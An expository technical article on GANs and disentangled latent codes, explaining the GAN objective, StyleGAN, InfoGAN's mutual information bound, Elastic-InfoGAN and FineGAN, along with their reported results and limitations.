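# Controlling GAN image generation without labels: unsupervised discovery of meaningful latent codes compared with weakly supervised disentanglement

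## What a GAN is and why its latent code is hard to control

A generative adversarial network (GAN) is a model that learns from a collection of images to produce new images of the same kind. It consists of two neural networks. The generator turns a vector of random numbers, called the latent code, into an image, and the discriminator estimates whether an image is real or generated. In a GAN for faces, the latent code determines the whole portrait, from the angle of the head to the colour of the wall behind it. A user who wants a particular portrait has to know which numbers to change, but in an ordinary GAN individual numbers rarely correspond to anything a person could name.

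Most of the founding work on giving meaning to the numbers in a GAN's latent code appeared between 2016 and 2022. By the end of that period, *A survey on GANs for computer vision* (Iglesias, Talavera and Díaz-Álvarez, 2022) was already comparing GANs with newer designs such as diffusion models, which build an image by removing noise in many small steps.

### How a GAN learns

Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues (2014), in *Generative Adversarial Nets*, introduced the method and compared it to a contest between counterfeiters and the police. The discriminator $D$ takes an image $x$ and returns a number $D(x)$ between 0 and 1, the probability that $x$ came from the training set. The generator $G$ takes a code $z$ and returns an image $G(z)$. Both networks share one objective, which the discriminator's training pushes up and the generator's training pushes down:

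$$\min_G \max_D \; \Big\{ \mathbb{E}_x \log D(x) \;+\; \mathbb{E}_z \log\big(1 - D(G(z))\big) \Big\}$$

The symbol $\mathbb{E}$ stands for an average, over training images in the first term and over random codes in the second. The first term is high when the discriminator assigns high probabilities to real images. The second, which is the only one the generator affects, is high when the discriminator assigns low probabilities to generated images.

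To start a training step, the program draws a batch of codes at random from a fixed distribution, usually Gaussian or uniform. The generator turns each code into a portrait. The program also picks an equal number of photographs from the training set, and the discriminator scores every image. Suppose a photograph gets 0.8 and a generated portrait gets 0.3. They contribute $\log 0.8 \approx -0.22$ and $\log(1 - 0.3) \approx -0.36$ to the objective. Backpropagation, the standard procedure for computing how each weight in a network affects a result, then gives the direction to move the discriminator's weights to raise the total. After a small move in that direction, the photograph would score slightly above 0.8 and the portrait slightly below 0.3.

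The program then updates the generator while the discriminator's weights stay fixed. It draws fresh codes, runs them through both networks and computes how the second term depends on the generator's weights. It then adjusts those weights to lower the objective, so that the same codes would yield portraits with slightly higher scores. In their experiments, Goodfellow and colleagues alternated one update of each network. Early in training, the discriminator gives the crude first images scores near zero, where $\log(1 - D(G(z)))$ is almost flat and provides only weak gradients for the generator. They therefore recommended maximising $\log D(G(z))$ instead, which has the same end point but gives much stronger gradients at the start.

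That end point is known exactly, at least for networks of unlimited capacity. Write $p_{\text{data}}$ for the distribution of training images and $p_g$ for that of generated images. For a fixed generator the best possible discriminator is $D^*(x) = p_{\text{data}}(x) / (p_{\text{data}}(x) + p_g(x))$. Substituting it into the objective leaves

$$C(G) = -\log 4 + 2\,\mathrm{JSD}(p_{\text{data}} \,\|\, p_g),$$

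where JSD, the Jensen–Shannon divergence, measures the difference between two distributions and is zero only when they are equal. A perfect generator therefore reproduces the distribution of the training images, and the best discriminator returns ½ for every image. Real training is less orderly. Iglesias and colleagues list instability among the common problems, along with mode collapse, in which many different codes produce nearly the same image.

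### Why the objective leaves the code without meaning

$C(G)$ depends on the generator only through $p_g$, so two generators that produce the same images equally often get the same value, even if they map codes to images differently.

A small example makes this concrete. Imagine a set of portraits that differ only in pose and hair colour, and measure each on a scale where it follows a standard normal distribution, independently of the other. One generator sets pose equal to the first number of the code, $z_1$, and hair colour equal to the second, $z_2$. Another generator uses

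$$\text{pose} = \frac{z_1 + z_2}{\sqrt{2}}, \qquad \text{hair colour} = \frac{z_1 - z_2}{\sqrt{2}}.$$

If $z_1$ and $z_2$ are independent standard normal variables, then so are these two combinations. Both generators therefore produce the same portraits with the same frequencies, and no discriminator can tell them apart. But the second generator's code is entangled, because raising $z_1$ by 1 changes both the head's angle and the hair, each by about 0.71. Turning the head alone requires equal changes to $z_1$ and $z_2$, which the user cannot know in advance.

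This works because a Gaussian with equal spread in every direction looks the same after any rotation or reflection. *On Implicit Regularization in $\beta$-VAEs* (2020) analyses this symmetry for a related family of models. A code of 512 numbers allows infinitely many rotations, and almost all of them mix the factors. In *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018) proved a similar result for any code whose components are independent, Gaussian or not.

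Experiments agree with the algebra. Chen, Duan and colleagues (2016), in *InfoGAN*, pointed out that a GAN places no restriction on how the generator uses its input. They trained an ordinary GAN on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, and gave it a ten-valued code beside the usual random numbers. One might hope for one digit per value. Changing the code instead altered the images in ways with no clear meaning, and an auxiliary network trained to recover the code from the images found little trace of it. A generator can thus ignore a code altogether as well as entangle it. (Chen and colleagues reserve the name "latent code" for the part of the input meant to carry meaning and call the rest noise, and several later methods do the same.)

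Entanglement can remain even when a GAN is trained to reduce it. In *A Spectral Regularizer for Unsupervised Disentanglement*, Ramesh, Choi and LeCun (2018) trained a face GAN with a penalty that encouraged individual numbers in the latent code to have distinct effects. Several numbers came to control a recognisable feature, such as the direction of the face. But one still changed gender, fringe and smile together, and another changed both the fringe and the colour of the lighting.

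### Two scores for image quality

The two standard quality scores cannot detect any of this, because they too depend only on the images. Both use Inception, a network trained to classify photographs.

The Inception Score, from Salimans, Goodfellow and colleagues (2016), in *Improved Techniques for Training GANs*, is high when the classifier assigns each generated image confidently to one class and the classes vary across images. The Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), from Heusel, Ramsauer and colleagues (2017), in *GANs Trained by a Two Time-Scale Update Rule*, measures how far generated images lie from real ones in Inception's feature space, and lower is better. It compares the mean $m$ and covariance $C$ of the features of generated images with the corresponding $m_w$ and $C_w$ for real ones:

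$$\mathrm{FID} = \|m - m_w\|^2 + \mathrm{Tr}\left(C + C_w - 2(CC_w)^{1/2}\right)$$

The Inception Score does not use real images, which is the main reason Heusel and colleagues wanted a replacement. When they added increasing noise, blur or black rectangles to face photographs, FID rose steadily, while the Inception Score fluctuated, stayed flat or sometimes improved. The two portrait generators above would score the same on either measure.

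### Factors, disentanglement and control

A factor of variation is a property that differs between images in a dataset, such as pose, colour or background. Disentanglement means that each code controls one factor and no other code affects that factor. Locatello and colleagues note that the field has no single accepted formal definition of disentanglement.

Ramesh and colleagues split the idea into two requirements, independence and interpretability. Independence requires that changing one number has a different effect from changing any other. Interpretability requires that the effect be a change in exactly one real attribute, such as age or lighting. Principal component analysis, a classical method for summarising data along perpendicular directions, meets the first requirement but often fails the second. A program can check whether two effects differ using only the generator, but deciding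 whether an effect amounts to "age" requires a person or labels.

The practical goal is controllable generation, in which a user sets the value of one factor and gets an image with that property while the rest of the image stays the same. This control has to come from the generator, which maps a code to an image. Much of the disentanglement literature concerns the encoder, a network that maps an image to a code describing its factors. Common scores such as the Mutual Information Gap (MIG) are usually used to evaluate encoders.

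Success at one task does not guarantee success at the other. An encoder could perfectly read pose and hair colour as separate numbers from the portraits in the example above, and the second generator would still alter both whenever a user changed $z_1$. In *Semi-Supervised StyleGAN for Disentanglement Learning*, Nie, Karras and colleagues (2020) compare the encoder to an art critic who can tell styles and skills apart but may be unable to paint. They knew of no clear evidence that a better disentangled encoder always comes with a better disentangled generator.

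An ordinary GAN has no encoder, so Ramesh and colleagues had to train one afterward to compute a standard score. The encoder sometimes failed to find a code that reproduced the image, which may have lowered their score.

### The variational autoencoder

Several methods for GANs borrow from the variational autoencoder (VAE), which Kingma and Welling (2013) introduced in *Auto-Encoding Variational Bayes*, a year before the GAN. A VAE is built with an encoder, which gives a distribution over codes for each training image. A decoder, the counterpart of the generator, reconstructs the image from a code drawn from that distribution. Training rewards accurate reconstruction and penalises the distance, measured by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, between the encoder's distribution and a fixed prior, usually a standard Gaussian. Many disentanglement methods strengthen or reshape that penalty.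 However, VAE samples tend to be blurry, and Nie and colleagues shrank their images to 128 pixels a side for a comparison because VAEs had trouble with anything larger.

### StyleGAN

Much of the high-resolution work uses StyleGAN, a generator that Karras, Laine and Aila (2018) designed at NVIDIA and introduced in *A Style-Based Generator Architecture for Generative Adversarial Networks*. Older generators receive the latent code once, at the first layer. In StyleGAN, a mapping network of eight fully connected layers first converts the code $z$, a vector of 512 numbers from a space called $\mathcal{Z}$, into another vector of 512 numbers, $w$, in an intermediate space called $\mathcal{W}$. The image starts from a learned constant, the same for every picture, and grows through 18 convolution layers, two at each resolution from 4×4 to 1024×1024 pixels.

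The vector $w$ enters at every one of those layers. A learned transformation turns it into a style, a pair of numbers $(y_{s,i}, y_{b,i})$ for each feature map $x_i$ (a grid of values that records where in the image some feature occurs). The layer then applies adaptive instance normalization, or AdaIN:

$$\mathrm{AdaIN}(x_i, y) = y_{s,i}\,\frac{x_i - \mu(x_i)}{\sigma(x_i)} + y_{b,i}$$

The fraction removes the map's mean $\mu$ and spread $\sigma$, and the style supplies new ones. Each style therefore controls only one convolution before the next style overrides it, which keeps its effects local. To strengthen this locality, Karras and colleagues generated some of the training images from two codes, switching from one to the other at a random layer. A separate noise input at each layer supplies details such as the placement of individual hairs.

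As a result, different layers control different scales of the picture. Karras and colleagues showed this by copying some styles from one generated face into another, and they saw a similar division in images of bedrooms.

| Layers | Resolution | Effect in faces | Effect in bedrooms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coarse | 4–8 | Pose, face shape, general hair style, eyeglasses | Camera viewpoint |
| Middle | 16–32 | Smaller facial features, hair style, eyes open or closed | Choice of furniture |
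| Fine | 64–1024 | Colour scheme and fine texture | Colours and details of materials |

The space $\mathcal{W}$ addresses another source of entanglement. Suppose a training set contains no long-haired men. Every code drawn from $\mathcal{Z}$ must give a plausible face, so no region of $\mathcal{Z}$ can correspond to long-haired men, and the mapping from codes to facial features has to curve to exclude that combination. The distribution of $w$ is not fixed in advance, so the mapping network can undo much of this curvature. Karras and colleagues hypothesised that training would favour this, since realistic images should be easier to produce from a disentangled input.

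Their measurements support the idea. For 40 facial attributes, they tested how well a flat boundary in the latent space separates faces with the attribute from faces without it. The $\mathcal{Z}$ of a traditional generator scored 10.78 and the $\mathcal{W}$ of StyleGAN scored 3.79 (lower is better). Putting a mapping network in front of the traditional generator produced a $\mathcal{W}$ that scored 6.52. It also improved FID from 5.25 to 4.87 but worsened the score of $\mathcal{Z}$ to 170.29, so image quality can evidently improve while the input space becomes much more tangled.

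A low score means that $\mathcal{W}$ contains a latent direction for many attributes, along which the images change consistently, but the individual numbers in $w$ need not have a meaning. Karras and colleagues also needed classifiers trained on labelled faces to find their boundaries, although the generator had seen no labels.

*Analyzing and Improving the Image Quality of StyleGAN* (2019) introduced a revised version, StyleGAN2. It applies the styles to the convolution weights instead of using AdaIN, and adds a penalty that encourages the image to change smoothly as $w$ moves. Later editing methods often use an extended space, $\mathcal{W}+$, which has a separate $w$ for each layer, as *StyleGAN2 Distillation for Feed-forward Image Manipulation* (2020) describes.

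### Two routes to control

Realism alone cannot determine what each number in the latent code does, so controlling the numbers requires a further constraint. One approach adds information about the training images, such as a box around the object, a coarse class label, or full labels for a small share of the images. The other uses only the images and relies on inductive bias, which is a preference built into the architecture, the distribution of codes, the loss or the training schedule. For example, StyleGAN separates coarse from fine features without labels because of how its network is laid out.

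Results with either approach depend heavily on image size. Low resolution here means 32 to 128 pixels a side, and high resolution means 256 to 1024. Researchers developed most disentanglement methods on low-resolution datasets such as dSprites, which contains 64×64-pixel images of white shapes on a black background. Images in FFHQ, the 70,000 face photographs that Karras and colleagues collected for StyleGAN, are 1024×1024 and so have 256 times as many pixels. FFHQ also has no complete list of factors to check a code against. Nie and colleagues therefore doubted that success on the simple datasets would carry over, and built synthetic high-resolution datasets with known factors to test this.

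## InfoGAN: codes that can be read back from the image

Chen and colleagues introduced InfoGAN in 2016. It adds an extra network to an ordinary GAN and requires that this network be able to recover some of the generator's input numbers from the image. Any number it can recover must affect the image. Training uses only images, in the hope that these numbers will control factors a person would recognise.

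### Noise and code

Chen and colleagues split the generator's input into two parts. The code $c$ is a short list of variables $c_1, \dots, c_L$, each meant to control one factor of variation. The noise $z$ is a longer vector that supplies the remaining detail. The user chooses a distribution for each code variable and makes the variables independent, so $P(c) = \prod_i P(c_i)$. For handwritten digits, a natural choice is one variable with ten equally likely categories for the digit and two continuous variables for the slant and thickness of the stroke.

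Splitting the input achieves nothing by itself, because the generator of an ordinary GAN can ignore the code. In symbols, $P_G(x \mid c) = P_G(x)$, and the noise provides all the variety. To exclude this solution, InfoGAN's training also raises the mutual information between the code and the generated image:

$$I(c; G(z,c)) = H(c) - H(c \mid G(z,c))$$

The entropy $H(c)$ measures the uncertainty about the code before anyone looks at the image, and the second term measures the uncertainty that remains afterwards. If the generator ignores $c$, the two terms are equal and the mutual information is zero. If the image fully determines the category, the second term is zero and the mutual information reaches its maximum, $H(c)$.

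### A bound that a network can compute

The remaining uncertainty depends on the posterior $P(c \mid x)$, the probability that the image $x$ came from the code $c$. Computing it exactly would mean considering every combination of code and noise that might have produced the image. Chen and colleagues instead trained an auxiliary network $Q(c \mid x)$ to estimate it, and used Barber and Agakov's 2003 technique to turn the estimate into a lower bound.

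The derivation begins by writing out the conditional entropy:

$$I(c; G(z,c)) = H(c) + \mathbb{E}_{x}\,\mathbb{E}_{c' \sim P(c|x)}[\log P(c' \mid x)]$$

The logarithm of $P$ equals the logarithm of $Q$ plus the logarithm of the ratio $P/Q$. Averaged over $c'$, the ratio term is the KL divergence between the true posterior and the network's estimate:

$$I(c; G(z,c)) = H(c) + \mathbb{E}_{x}\Big[\mathbb{E}_{c' \sim P(c|x)}[\log Q(c' \mid x)] + D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(P(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,Q(\cdot \mid x)\big)\Big]$$

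A KL divergence is never negative, so the expression without it is a lower bound. One obstacle remains, because $c'$ still has to come from the unknown posterior. But suppose the program draws a code $c$, generates $x$ from it, and could then draw $c'$ from the posterior for $x$. The pair $(c', x)$ would have exactly the same joint distribution as the pair $(c, x)$. The program can therefore use the code it started with:

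$$L_I(G,Q) = \mathbb{E}_{c \sim P(c),\, x \sim G(z,c)}[\log Q(c \mid x)] + H(c) \;\le\; I(c; G(z,c))$$

This formula is easy to compute. The program draws $c$ itself, so the correct code for every generated image is available without any label. The bound is lower than the true mutual information by the average KL divergence, which shrinks as $Q$ improves.

With $V(D,G)$ for the ordinary GAN objective and $\lambda$ for the weight of the new term, the full objective is

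$$\min_{G,Q}\max_{D}\; V(D,G) - \lambda L_I(G,Q).$$

For example, a code might have ten equally likely categories, of which the program draws category 3. If $Q$ gives that category a probability of 0.6 based on the image, the image contributes $\ln 0.6 + \ln 10 \approx -0.51 + 2.30 = 1.79$ to the bound. A probability of 0.1, the same as random guessing, would contribute zero. Training then adjusts $Q$ to predict the category more accurately and the generator to make it easier to predict. A reviewer for NIPS (2016), which accepted the paper, suggested describing the method in these terms, as a GAN with an extra branch that predicts part of the code.

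The branch adds little computation because, in most of the experiments, $Q$ shares all its convolutional layers with the discriminator and adds only a small output section. $Q$ returns a probability for each category of a categorical code, and the mean and standard deviation of a Gaussian for a continuous code. Chen and colleagues found that $\lambda = 1$ was sufficient for categorical codes, but they typically used a smaller value for continuous ones to keep the new term on the same scale as the GAN objective.

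A high value of the bound shows that the code affects the image, but not that the effect is large or meaningful. Yu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Controlling Dependence in Implicit Generative Models via Spread Mutual Information*, give an example with a code $Y$ that is either −1 or +1. The output is a pair $(Z, aY)$, where $Z$ is random noise and $a$ sets how far apart the two kinds of output lie. The mutual information is $\log 2$ for every $a$ above zero, so a barely visible difference counts as much as a large one. To fix this, they add noise to the output before measuring the information. A high value also doesn't rule out entanglement, because rotated codes are just as informative, as Zhu, Xu and Tao point out in *Where and What?* (2021).

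The bound is also used outside image generation. *Knowledge-guided generative surrogate modeling for high-dimensional design optimization under scarce data* (2026) lists applications in language processing, mechanical design and aerodynamics, but describes InfoGAN as unsuitable for engineering problems with little data. *FinGAN* (2025) applies the bound to radio signal strengths, using positions on a floor plan as the code. The meaning of this code is known from the start, and the bound only ensures that the generator uses it.

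### Handwritten digits

On MNIST, Chen and colleagues used one categorical code with ten equally likely values, two continuous codes spread evenly between −1 and 1, and 62 noise variables. The entropy of the categorical code is

$$H(c_1) = -\sum_{k=1}^{10} 0.1 \ln 0.1 = \ln 10 \approx 2.30,$$

and during training the bound quickly rose to about 2.30. $Q$ could then name the category of a generated image almost without error.

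To test whether the categories correspond to digits, Chen and colleagues matched each category to a digit and used $Q$ to classify MNIST images. $Q$ was wrong on 5% of them, including a 7 that it classified as a 9. They used the digit labels only for this test, after training had formed the categories.

One continuous code came to control the rotation of the digit and the other its width. As the rotation or width changed, the generator also adjusted the thickness and style of the strokes, which kept the digit looking natural. The effects continued smoothly when Chen and colleagues set the codes to values between −2 and 2, twice the range used in training.

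### Faces, chairs and street numbers

The other four datasets were rendered 3D faces, rendered 3D chairs, Street View House Numbers (SVHN) and CelebA (about 200,000 celebrity photographs).

| Dataset | Image size | Codes | Factors shown |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3D faces | 32×32, grey | 5 continuous | Horizontal angle, elevation, lighting, width of face |
| 3D chairs | 64×64, grey | 3 with 20 categories, 1 continuous | Rotation, width |
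| SVHN | 32×32, colour | 4 with 10 categories, 4 continuous | Lighting, digits beside the central one |
| CelebA | 32×32, colour | 10 with 10 categories | Horizontal angle, glasses, hair style, emotion |

The paper's main text and appendix give different numbers of codes for chairs and SVHN. The table uses the numbers from the appendix, where the counts add up to the stated size of the generator's input.

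The face and chair datasets allowed a comparison with DC-IGN, a 2015 model that learned pose and lighting from images grouped by the factor that varied. InfoGAN found those factors without the grouping, and also found the width of the face, which nobody had labelled. On CelebA, one categorical code divided the angle of the head into steps. This result is more surprising because CelebA contains real photographs with large differences in pose and cluttered backgrounds.

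All these images are tiny by current standards. A 32×32 picture has 1,024 pixels, about a thousandth as many as an FFHQ photograph, so the experiments could not show whether the method would work on images that large. Nie and colleagues later tested this with Info-StyleGAN, which adds a similar term to StyleGAN.

### How unsupervised the results were

InfoGAN was trained without labels, but people who knew which factors they wanted made several choices around the training. For each factor of the faces and chairs, Chen and colleagues trained five times from different random starting points and showed the run that most resembled earlier supervised results. They say they did this to allow direct comparison. The figures therefore show the best of five runs, and choosing it required knowing the desired factor in advance.

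The settings also differed from factor to factor. On the faces, the weight $\lambda$ was 0.2 for the horizontal angle and 0.1 for elevation and lighting, and all three had different learning rates. Face width and lighting were the only two face factors that came from the same network. On the chairs, the weight on the continuous code was 10 for rotation and 0.05 for width, a 200-fold difference. The figures therefore show that each control can emerge under some setting, but they do not show one generator with separate controls for angle, elevation and lighting, which is what a user would want.

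The NIPS reviewers warmly recommended the paper but raised several of these points. One noted that fixing ten categories for MNIST uses knowledge that may be unavailable in practice. Another asked whether some runs produce entangled codes, and observed that changing the angle of a face sometimes also changed the person's identity. Others objected that the paper showed only selected codes and reported hardly any measurements.

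In *Disentangling by Factorising* (2018), Kim and Mnih retrained InfoGAN on MNIST with the published settings. In every run, the discriminator eventually broke down and classified all images as real, so they took their results from earlier in training. Five randomly chosen runs gave inconsistent codes. Changing a continuous code or the noise alone often changed the digit, and different categories produced the same digit. A more stable variant, InfoWGAN-GP, prevented the breakdown but not the other problems.

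Kim and Mnih then tried InfoWGAN-GP on dSprites, a dataset of white shapes, with codes matching the true factors: three categories for the three shapes, and four continuous codes for size, orientation and the two coordinates. Even the best run learned only size, and put information about position into the categorical code. Kim and Mnih were proposing a rival method based on the VAE and did not tune InfoGAN's architecture extensively, although a larger network gave similar scores. *InfoGAN-CR and ModelCentrality* (2019), which adds a training penalty to InfoGAN, reports better average results for a modified InfoGAN, but its 50 fresh runs still included occasional failures with very poor disentanglement.

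The reruns suggest that training can produce the clean codes shown in the original figures, but not reliably. Jeon, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *IB-GAN*, also describe InfoGAN as struggling on CelebA and the 3D chairs. They attribute this to the fixed distribution of codes and the lack of an upper limit on the information the codes carry.

### Choosing the codes in advance

An InfoGAN user has to decide how many codes to use, which to make categorical and how many categories to give each of those. Kim and Mnih tested how much this matters on MNIST. With only two categories, the continuous codes and the noise encoded much of the information about the digit. With 20, the continuous codes still encoded some of it. Adding a third continuous code also moved information about the digit out of the categorical code. A VAE is less sensitive to the number of codes, because it can leave surplus ones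 unused.

The codes also form a flat list. The objective does not allow one code to refine another, as a breed refines a species, so two codes that ought to be nested will be independent. Chen and colleagues named hierarchical codes as a possible extension.

A third choice is the probability of each category, which InfoGAN fixes as equal. This suits MNIST, whose ten digits are about equally common. If 20% of the images were zeros and 5% were ones, the categories could not correspond one-to-one with digits. Each category would still produce 10% of the output, so to match the data, the generator would have to spread the zeros over at least two categories and put other digits in any category that contained ones.

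### Elastic-InfoGAN and unequal classes

Ojha, Singh and colleagues (2019), in *Elastic-InfoGAN*, addressed this by learning the probabilities $p_1, \dots, p_k$ along with the networks. Drawing a category is normally an abrupt choice, through which backpropagation cannot pass. They replaced it with a smooth approximation, the Gumbel-Softmax distribution:

$$c_i = \frac{(p_i\, e^{g_i})^{1/\tau}}{\sum_{j} (p_j\, e^{g_j})^{1/\tau}}$$

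Each $g_i$ is a random number drawn from a fixed distribution. With a small temperature $\tau$ (0.1 in the paper), one entry of $c$ is close to 1 and the rest are close to 0, as in an ordinary draw, but small changes to $p_i$ still have a computable effect on $c$. The probabilities all start equal because training worked poorly when they started out very uneven.

Correct probabilities allow categories to match objects but do not ensure it. The generator might group digits by slant, or cars by the direction they face. Ojha and colleagues therefore added a contrastive loss that uses an altered copy of each real image, such as a mirrored car or a digit rotated by up to 10 degrees. The loss pushes $Q$ to compute similar features for each image and its copy, and different features for other images in the batch.

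They tested the method on artificially unbalanced versions of MNIST and of three sets of rendered objects, and on YouTube-Faces, where the 40 people have 53 to 695 images each. A separate classifier identified the object in every generated image. The score is normalized mutual information (NMI), which is 0 if the categories are unrelated to the true classes and 1 if they match exactly.

| Dataset | InfoGAN, equal probabilities | InfoGAN, true probabilities | Learned probabilities only | Elastic-InfoGAN |
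|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.777 | 0.783 | 0.836 | 0.889 |
| YouTube-Faces | 0.666 | 0.694 | 0.760 | 0.792 |
| 3D cars | 0.499 | 0.451 | 0.400 | 0.850 |
| 3D chairs | 0.253 | 0.174 | 0.236 | 0.650 |
| ShapeNet | 0.638 | 0.549 | 0.603 | 0.790 |

Elastic-InfoGAN scored highest on all five datasets. On the cars, its standard deviation across runs was 0.068, compared with 0.205 for InfoGAN. But giving InfoGAN the true class proportions barely helped on MNIST and lowered the average score on all three sets of rendered objects, so unequal classes cannot fully explain its poor results there. Ojha and colleagues suggest that near-duplicate images make the effective size of a class differ from the number of images in it.

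Adding the contrastive loss produced the gain on the rendered objects. This loss is an inductive bias in the strict sense, because it adds no information about any single image. But people chose the permitted alterations, judging that a mirrored car is still the same car.

The remedy treats every other image as different, which is wrong when two images share a class. The chance of this for two random images is $\sum_i p_i^2$. It averaged 0.119 on the unbalanced MNIST sets, close to the 0.1 of a balanced one, but it approaches 1 when a single class dominates. Ojha and colleagues therefore name highly skewed data as a limitation. They also set the number of categories to the true number of classes, but some categories for YouTube-Faces still duplicated each other.

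Later work extended the learning of proportions. *Textual Manifold-based Defense Against Natural Language Adversarial Examples* (2022) applies InfoGAN to representations of text and re-estimates the category probabilities from $Q$'s predictions on real data. Redundant categories end up with zero probability, so the user only has to choose a large enough number of categories. For images, *Stein Latent Optimization for Generative Adversarial Networks* (Hwang, Kim and colleagues, 2021) replaces the categories with a learned mixture of Gaussians. On a set of small photographs that was 70% frogs and 30% planes, its method, SLOGAN, estimated the proportions as 0.69 and 0.31.

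Hwang and colleagues' comparison on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, shows that InfoGAN's success on digits does not carry over to this dataset, even though its ten classes are equally common. On real test images, InfoGAN's NMI was 0.03 and SLOGAN's was 0.34. They still set the number of mixture components by hand, and left a principled way to learn the number and hierarchy of attributes to future work.

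## FineGAN: using bounding boxes to separate background, shape and appearance

InfoGAN recovers its codes from the whole image, so a category can describe the background as easily as the object. Singh, Ojha and Lee (2018) trained InfoGAN on photographs of birds, and images with the same category showed the same bird in front of the same background. Their alternative, FineGAN, builds each image in layers, with separate codes for the background, the object's shape and the object's appearance (its colour and texture). Training requires bounding boxes, rectangles that mark where the object is, in addition to the images.

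### Three stages

FineGAN takes a noise vector $z$ and three categorical codes: $b$ for the background, $p$ (the parent code) for shape and $c$ (the child code) for appearance. For birds, $p$ has 20 values and $c$ has 200. Each parent has ten children of its own, so a child code also determines the parent code. During training $b$ always equals $c$, because objects and backgrounds are correlated in photographs. Otherwise, the discriminator could identify generated images by unlikely pairings, such as ducks in trees.

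| Stage | Inputs | Output | Training signal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Background | $z$, $b$ | Background $\mathcal{B}$ | Comparison with real background patches |
| Parent | $z$, $p$, $\mathcal{B}$ | Outline on the background, $\mathcal{P}$ | Recovery of $p$ from the object |
| Child | Parent features, $c$, $\mathcal{P}$ | Finished image $\mathcal{C}$ | Comparison with real images, recovery of $c$ from the object |

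In the background stage, a generator turns $z$ and $b$ into a scene with no object in it. The code $b$ selects the type of scenery, such as water or leaves, and the noise $z$ supplies the details.

The parent stage computes features $F_p$ from $z$ and $p$, and turns them into a foreground $\mathcal{P}_f$ and a mask $\mathcal{P}_m$. The mask is a map of values between 0 and 1 that indicates which pixels belong to the object. The two layers are then combined pixel by pixel:

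$$\mathcal{P} = \mathcal{P}_m \odot \mathcal{P}_f + (1 - \mathcal{P}_m) \odot \mathcal{B}$$

The mask is 1 where the foreground covers the background and 0 where the background shows through. The result is a hollow, textureless bird on a finished background.

The child stage takes $F_p$ and the child code, produces a second foreground and mask, and lays them over $\mathcal{P}$ in the same way:

$$\mathcal{C} = \mathcal{C}_m \odot \mathcal{C}_f + (1 - \mathcal{C}_m) \odot \mathcal{P}$$

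All three stages train together on the loss $10\,\mathcal{L}_b + \mathcal{L}_p + \mathcal{L}_c$. The child loss $\mathcal{L}_c$ combines the ordinary GAN objective on the finished images with InfoGAN's mutual information term, which uses a network $D_c$ to predict $c$ from the masked foreground $\mathcal{C}_m \odot \mathcal{C}_f$.

### The parent stage has nothing to imitate

A GAN objective needs real examples. Photographs provide complete birds for the child stage and patches of scenery for the background stage, but no photograph shows a bird that has a shape and no colouring. The parent stage therefore has no real-or-fake discriminator, and its loss consists of the mutual information term alone:

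$$\mathcal{L}_p = \max_{D_p,\, G_p} \; \mathbb{E}_{z,p}\big[\log D_p(p \mid \mathcal{P}_m \odot \mathcal{P}_f)\big]$$

Here $G_p$ denotes the parent stage's generators, and $D_p$ plays the same role as $Q$ in InfoGAN. Because $D_p$ and $D_c$ receive only the masked object, changing the background cannot reduce either code's loss.

The difference in the number of codes is meant to separate shape from appearance. A child code carries $\ln 200 \approx 5.30$ nats of information, including $\ln 20 \approx 3.00$ from its parent. If the shape already reveals the parent, the remaining $\ln 10 \approx 2.30$ nats must come from something that differs among ten birds of the same shape, probably colour and texture.

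But $\mathcal{L}_p$ has no term for shape, so dividing birds into 20 colours would satisfy it equally well. Singh and colleagues rely on the fact that many classes in their datasets share a shape and differ in colouring, as the yellow-billed and black-billed cuckoos do. This part of the method is thus an inductive bias that depends on the data having that structure.

FineGAN's results depend on its layers as well as its codes. Singh and colleagues gave InfoGAN both a parent and a child code and trained it to make both recoverable from its images. Its FID on birds improved only from 13.20 to 12.84, and images with the same parent code shared no visible feature.

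### Where the boxes enter

Every photograph in a bird dataset contains a bird, so a background generator trained to imitate whole photographs would learn to draw birds too. The bounding boxes let FineGAN train this generator using only the parts of each photograph that contain no bird.

The background discriminator $D_b$ returns a 24×24 grid of scores, each for a 34×34-pixel region. Only regions completely outside the bounding box serve as real examples. A second network, $D_{aux}$, which shares all but its last layer with $D_b$, learns to classify regions as inside or outside the box, and the generator is trained to produce regions that $D_{aux}$ classifies as background.

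Singh and colleagues also used the bounding boxes to crop every training image to 1.5 times its box, which makes the objects more uniform in size and position.

The boxes can come from a detector that recognises birds in general, so nobody has to identify the species. The losses for $p$ and $c$ do not use the boxes. Singh and colleagues call FineGAN unsupervised, but *Cluster-guided Image Synthesis with Unconditional Models* (Georgopoulos, Chrysos and colleagues, 2021) describes its boxes as a weak supervision signal.

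### Results on birds, dogs and cars

The experiments used 11,788 photographs of 200 bird species (the CUB dataset), 12,000 of 120 dog breeds (Stanford Dogs) and 8,144 of 196 car models (Stanford Cars). FineGAN generated images of 128×128 pixels. The table gives FID, computed with an Inception network fine-tuned on each dataset. Simple-GAN is FineGAN's final stage alone, without the mutual information term, and StackGAN-v2 is a GAN that generates images at several scales.

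| Model | Birds | Dogs | Cars |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple-GAN | 16.69 | 261.85 | 33.35 |
| InfoGAN | 13.20 | 29.34 | 17.63 |
| StackGAN-v2 | 13.60 | 31.39 | 16.28 |
| FineGAN | 11.25 | 25.66 | 16.03 |

FineGAN scored best on all three datasets, though only narrowly on cars. On birds, adding InfoGAN's term to Simple-GAN improved the score more (by 3.49) than adding the layers and hierarchy to InfoGAN did (by 1.95).

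The evidence for control consists mostly of selected images. In these, changing the child code $c$ with the parent code $p$ fixed alters the plumage but not the shape, while changing $p$ with $c$ fixed alters the shape but not the plumage. The noise $z$ turned out to control pose and position. Images made after training with the ties between codes removed, such as ducks in front of foliage and a red seagull, are stronger evidence. FineGAN never had to produce these combinations during training, so it had not simply memorised whole scenes.

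To check the masks numerically, Singh and colleagues trained a network to predict the parent mask from a generated image, then applied it to all the real photographs in CUB. The predicted masks had a mean intersection over union of 75.6% with hand-drawn ones. (Intersection over union is the area two masks share, divided by the total area they cover.) The researchers also found that 70% of the child mask lay within the parent mask, so the child stage mostly colours the shape it receives but also alters the outline somewhat.

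The number of parents had a modest effect on the Inception Score for birds:

| Parent codes | Inception Score |
|---|---|
| 5 | 46.68 |
| 10 | 52.11 |
| 20 | 52.53 |
| 40 | 49.62 |
| 20, with 5 to 20 children each | 51.83 |

The score does not show whether $p$ still represents shape when there are 5 or 40 parents.

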